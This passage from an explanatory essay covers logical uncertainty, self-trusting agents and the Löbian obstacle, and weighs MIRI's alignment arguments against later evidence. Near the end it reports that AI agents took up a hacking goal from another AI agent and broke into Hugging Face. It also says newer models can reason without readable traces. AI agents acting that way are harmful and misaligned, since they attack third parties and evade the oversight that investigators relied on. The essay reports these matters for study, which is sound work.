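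The first result handles the five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" is always right, so the agent eventually takes the $10 almost every time. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this the way the rich trader did, because the agent has to act on optimistic hypotheses until they fail but doesn't have to act on pessimistic ones.

The theory also covers a decision problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. One option gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent can't know both rewards and always choose the larger, because choosing either option makes the other one better. A BRIA learns to choose the first option, because it gets 0 whenever it tries the second.

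Such agents can be built by holding an auction among hypotheses for control of each decision. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises. The winner pays its bid out of its budget and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. A hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever, but the total allowance paid out in a round shrinks towards 0. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.

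But a BRIA has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more reward than it expects, which is dangerous if an action could cause irreversible harm. Like a logical inductor, it may also behave badly for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time. It aims only at the reward in the current round, so the theory offers no obvious help with counterfactual mugging, in which paying always loses money in the round when the predictor asks. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs.

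### Programs that read each other's code

The last result in their paper is about two BRIAs playing a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. They can also settle arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone, so the theory doesn't predict which pattern they will settle into.

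Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs, including DupocBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. PA can prove this, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a proof of P. Löb's theorem was also behind the mistake of the agent with the $5. According to Levine, how large k must be is still an open problem.

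Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Therefore, for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

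CupodBot loses here because of logical uncertainty. DupocBot's defection is a mathematical fact that a long enough proof would establish, but no proof of k symbols does. CupodBot treats its failure to find a proof as evidence of cooperation. A larger k doesn't help when DupocBot has the same k.

Duclaux and colleagues then consider programs that have only a probability distribution over their possible opponents. One version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents that it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and those opponents have a total probability of 0.7, it cooperates. These probabilities express empirical uncertainty about which program the opponent is. For each possible program, the proof search still gives only a yes or a no. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving programs more information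 about each other increased cooperation.

Another approach, in *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), avoids proofs. Each player chooses a number, and its chance of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's. Each player then adjusts its number to increase its own payoff. Typical payoffs are 5 for exploiting the other player, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. With these payoffs, the paper's formula shows that players at an even starting point first move towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7 and towards defection if it is below. Neither player faces logical uncertainty, because a quick calculation gives both players' behaviour.

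For programs too complicated for either method, an agent could fall back on logical induction, as Levine suggests, and cooperate whenever the price of "the opponent cooperates" is above, say, 90 cents. But if two copies of that agent play each other, a high price leads both to cooperate and a low price leads both to defect, so either price would be correct. Copies that rely on proofs instead cooperate by Löb's theorem, whereas the logical induction criterion doesn't seem to favour either outcome.

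## The argument that this matters for AI alignment

Few existing agents have to cooperate with exact copies of themselves or prove theorems about their own code. Many of the people who studied these problems had future AI systems in mind and hoped to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's case for this work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, two years before *Logical Induction* appeared. They divide alignment into three tasks: building a system that reliably pursues the goals it has, working out what those goals should be, and making sure the system lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They put logical uncertainty under the first task.

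### From uncomputed consequences to unreliable systems

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable system chooses plans by their consequences, and it can't compute most of those consequences. Nearly all its reasoning is therefore logically uncertain.
2. Probability theory, game theory and other standard tools for analysing reasoning assume logical omniscience, so they can't show whether reasoning of this kind is any good.
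3. Without such an account, designers can only test the system, and tests don't cover situations that nobody thought of.
4. A mistake by a system more capable than its designers could be catastrophic, so testing isn't enough.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that some of the theory has to be developed before the systems are built. They repeated the point in a 2015 report on logical uncertainty, which MIRI presented as part of its research agenda.

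The first premise is hard to dispute, since an agent smaller than its world can't fully simulate the consequences of its plans. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, goes further by treating the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f(a) be how good the world will be if the system takes action a. The system may know how f is defined but be unable to calculate it, so it takes the action with the highest estimated value of f(a).

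This means the system maximises its estimates, errors included. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have an estimate of about 2.5 on average, but it is still worth 0. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. In this example, the only consequence is that the chosen plan turns out worse than estimated. But if the system overrates complicated plans because their drawbacks take longer to find, it will keep choosing them, and an observer might think it wanted complexity for its own sake. A designer who doesn't understand how the estimates go wrong can't say what the system is optimising in practice.

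Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 to show why testing may not reveal such problems. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, had to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

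Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical version of the worry. In their example, a program prints 1 over and over, and printing even one 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. Someone who only watches the program can't be certain it is safe until they have waited longer than the longest such delay for any program of the same length. That longest delay grows faster with program length than any computable function.

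That is a worst case, which assumes an observer who can't understand the code at all. Demski and Garrabrant make this assumption because the output of machine learning is often hard to analyse. The third premise is too strong if designers can partly understand a system without a general theory of its reasoning. ARC is seeking this kind of partial understanding by trying to estimate a network's rare failures from its weights, although its approach requires a theory of heuristic arguments.

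Soares and Fallenstein compare the role of a theory of logical uncertainty to that of game trees in chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without understanding what it approximates. They don't claim that a theory would by itself show that a system is safe. They admit that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they argue that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can kill people.

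### Trusting a successor whose choices one can't predict

The argument is strongest for a system that builds a more capable successor or rewrites itself. If people build only the first version, everything later versions do depends on how well the first one reasoned about them. In 2015 MIRI released a separate report by Fallenstein and Soares on this problem.

The first version can't work out what its successor will do in every situation. If it could, it would gain nothing by delegating those choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its exact choices.

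People do this already. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, didn't know which moves it would make. But as the LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how it searched through possible moves, and this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and trusts their later self to handle the details.

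Soares and Fallenstein distinguish verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement from verifying an artificial general that must run an entire war. Existing methods might work for the drone, but the general would need the freedom to invent strategies that nobody had considered.

Classical decision theory can't describe this kind of trust. A logically omniscient agent that knows its successor will act rationally also knows exactly what the successor will do. The successor's choices are unpredictable only to an agent that can't work out the consequences of what it knows, so a theory of Vingean reflection needs a theory of logical uncertainty.

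### The Löbian obstacle

Most early work on this problem used agents that prove theorems. Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
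2. If PA proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can prove the first step in PA by examining the successor's program. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means the parent would have to find a safety proof for everything the successor might do, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

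The parent could instead use a stronger theory, made up of PA and the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. It could then trust a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses the stronger theory. Each generation must therefore reason in a weaker theory than the one before. A parent that starts with 100 layers of such assumptions can have 100 generations of successors, but the last uses PA and can't approve a successor that also uses PA.

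One reviewer of MIRI's work suggested adding enough layers for any finite number of generations. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but misses the purpose of the research. MIRI's researchers thought the failure showed that existing models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and they wanted to find out why, not to build agents out of arithmetic.

### Putting a task off forever

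An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by trusting its later versions without a good reason, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. Each day it may leave the job to the next day's version, as long as it concludes that some later version will press the button.

An agent that trusts its later versions can argue that tomorrow's version will either press the button or correctly conclude that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it today. But every later version can reason the same way, and then none of them ever presses it. Demski and Garrabrant describe such agents as consistent but unsound.

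This example no longer works if delay reduces the value of pressing the button. If the value falls by a tenth each day, pressing the button today is better than anything tomorrow's version of the agent can do. But an agent that discounts the future like this treats losses as negligible if they are far enough away, and many people wouldn't accept that if the loss were the end of civilisation.

Some formal constructions avoid both problems. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems, mentions two and asks what more researchers want, since their dissatisfaction with these constructions seems poorly articulated. In part, they want results that cover more kinds of agent. Demski and Garrabrant say the existing results apply only to limited decision procedures, such as those of agents that aim for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

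### What logical inductors add

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors offers a probabilistic way around the Löbian obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that an inductor would defer to its later confidence in a claim even if it now considers the claim unlikely and can't yet compute the later belief. An agent that trusts a more capable successor has to defer to it in much the same way.

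However, the later prices come from the same algorithm after more computing time, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a successor with a new design. It also covers only beliefs, so a successor could have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue a different goal. Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, the theorem holds only in the limit.

Probabilistic trust may be too weak for a long line of successors. If an agent is 99% sure that each new version will be sound, and failures are independent, the chance that all 100 versions will be sound is about 37%. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a system might therefore benefit from something like the formal methods that engineers use for autopilot software, even if most of its reasoning was probabilistic.

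The theorem doesn't prevent procrastination either. No finite period of waiting refutes the sentence "someone will press the button on some day", so its probability stays above 0 forever unless the theory can prove that nobody will ever press the button. A deadline would fix this, since the sentence "someone will press the button before day 1,000" is refuted if everyone waits until day 1,000.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study choices more directly. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. (Soares and Fallenstein had warned that similar obstacles carried over into early probabilistic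 logics, so using probabilities isn't enough in itself.)

Their simplest theorem is about an updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects the agent's payoff, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation makes no separate later decisions that it would need to trust.

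If the agent chooses each action separately, it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red, then red looks better, although green both times pays the most. One theorem for such agents assumes that these problems don't arise. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say results of this type are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

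*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin) proposes that a program should be able to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. One could then prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. This seems a promising way to avoid the Löbian obstacle, because a checker can examine each change as it comes, so nobody has to endorse all future changes in advance. But it works only for properties we can state formally, and nobody has yet done that for "doesn't harm people."

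### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set up a review of five of MIRI's papers and results before deciding on a grant. Soares says the twelve anonymous reviewers included four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations" about the research.

According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought that the research had limited potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other directions. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, developers build the most capable systems with deep learning, so this judgement is more relevant than it was in 2016.

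Soares had expected some of this scepticism. Before the reviews, he gave a 45% chance that the advisers would rate the inductive coherence paper's importance to AI risk as "bad", and a 20% chance that they would rate it as "good".

The grants are weak evidence about whether the argument is correct, and the reviewers' reasons are more useful than the amounts. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI for raising the problem of alignment early and for increasing the supply of researchers. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, and explained that in 2016 Open Philanthropy had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge.

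### Systems that reason without a theory

One reviewer expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems, and doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter for such systems. Another reviewer thought the obstacle would probably not affect a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs.

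Soares agreed with much of this, and pointed out that people more or less manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that if a heuristic approximates something that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. Paradoxes of self-reference aren't confined to logic, so designers would still benefit from knowing which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

This reply is only partly convincing, because it gives a reason to study self-reference but doesn't show that a trained system needs its designers to have understood self-reference. Evolution produced human mathematicians without any theory of logical uncertainty, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge.

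They also use evolution to argue the other way. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced people who want many other things, some of whom understand evolution and manipulate it. So a search process can produce good reasoners that don't share its objective. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that capable systems need the theory than against the claim that their designers need some kind of understanding.

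Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers was over two of his other beliefs: that aligning a smarter-than-human system would be much harder without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people built first. So far, the dominance of deep learning counts against the second belief.

### Guarantees in the limit and systems that exist

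Another reviewer thought asymptotic results were the wrong thing to worry about, and wanted to know whether a particular, fixed system behaved reasonably. The reviewer's example was Q-learning, which trains a system to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Q-learning systematically overestimates rewards because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates, like the agent choosing among 100 worthless plans. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. This improved the performance of deep learning systems.

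The same reviewer noted that a system could miss a class of patterns and still be safe if it was well calibrated. A system with inductive coherence could be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct any mistake given more computing time.

Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He said MIRI wanted to extend ideal Bayesian reasoning to questions about mathematics and computer programs, not to find practical algorithms. Since the existing ideals were uncomputable, he said, even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress.

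That defends MIRI's choice of topic, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question about a fixed system. Developers can't use the criterion to certify a system, because no finite record can show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor. But the criterion does suggest a finite test. A logical inductor must eventually remove any bias that a fast selection rule can find, so developers could search for simple rules that pick out claims on which a system is overconfident. Such a test would give no guarantee about claims outside the sample.

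### Good reasoning in the service of a bad goal

Better reasoning also helps a system whose goals are wrong. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a reliable agent design is beneficial only if the agent pursues desirable outcomes, and their agenda treats choosing goals as a separate problem. Demski and Garrabrant add that optimisation amplifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want. A better optimiser could therefore make a slightly wrong goal more dangerous.

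Good goals aren't enough to make an AI safe. Levine gives the example of a drone whose goal determines whether it brings someone a pizza or a bomb. Even with the friendly goal, a drone with a bad map might leave the pizza in the middle of a motorway. This example supports the claim that reasoning matters for safety, but not the stronger claim that reasoning is the part of alignment that most needs work.

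The research also risks adding capability without adding safety. Soares and Fallenstein say they looked for tools useful for aligned systems in particular, rather than for intelligent systems in general. Logical uncertainty doesn't fit this description very well, because a fast and accurate way of estimating uncomputed consequences would help any system plan. Logical induction avoids this risk mainly because it is too slow to use.

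Soares argues, though, that a sufficiently advanced system has reasons to correct its own irrationalities, so a safety measure that relies on keeping it bad at reasoning may not last.

By the time of *Embedded Agency*, MIRI's researchers were making a more modest case. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that developers will try to build powerful systems while using confused basic concepts of what an agent is. They say that they don't imagine future systems failing because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and that in most cases they aren't trying to connect each research problem with a specific failure. They compare their research to science and more direct alignment work to engineering. This version is easier to accept than the 2014 argument but harder to test, because it doesn't predict any particular failure that the theory would prevent.

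### Evidence from language models

Language models now give probabilities for mathematical claims, so researchers can measure how well calibrated they are. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics. They asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. The models got most questions wrong but usually stated high confidence, and by their measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was over 70 percentage points. Later models answer many more questions correctly, so these figures don't describe the systems of 2026.

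Even for the models of early 2025, the result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks, because the organisers had screened out questions that leading models could answer. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 800 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 0. A fair test has to choose the questions without using the model's mistakes. The calibration theorems for logical inductors have a similar restriction, since the selection rule must be fast and can't look up the answers.

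In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If most of the results hold up, the release is strong evidence that training can produce advanced mathematical reasoning without an implementation of logical induction or anything like it. That supports the reviewers who expected heuristic reasoners. But it doesn't refute Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 warning that people might build powerful systems long before they had the tools to use them safely.

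The manuscripts also provide little evidence of how well the model judges claims it hasn't proved. When a proof is written in Lean, the model's confidence is irrelevant, because the checker verifies the proof. The checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and Levine describes a hypothetical tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than its user wanted. For the other manuscripts, readers must check the argument themselves or rely on the model's judgement. To measure that judgement, they would need to know how confident the model was in each claim, including those it abandoned.

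Even if experts checked all 722 manuscripts and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming independent errors. That might be excellent for a mathematician, but not for a system that makes thousands of dangerous decisions. A system that is well calibrated on mathematical claims may also not be well calibrated about its own plans or successors, where it might have no similar record to learn from.

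Recent incidents bear more directly on whether poor reasoning about uncomputed consequences is the main danger. Levine describes the July 2026 hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking into the site. They got this goal from another AI agent, not a human. If this description is right, the problem was the agents' goals, and more accurate probabilities might only have made the agents more effective.

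Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the agents had written out their reasoning in readable text. Levine warns that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing it out. Developers will then need other ways to find out what a system is trying to achieve, and a theory of logical uncertainty can help only if someone connects it to what trained networks compute.
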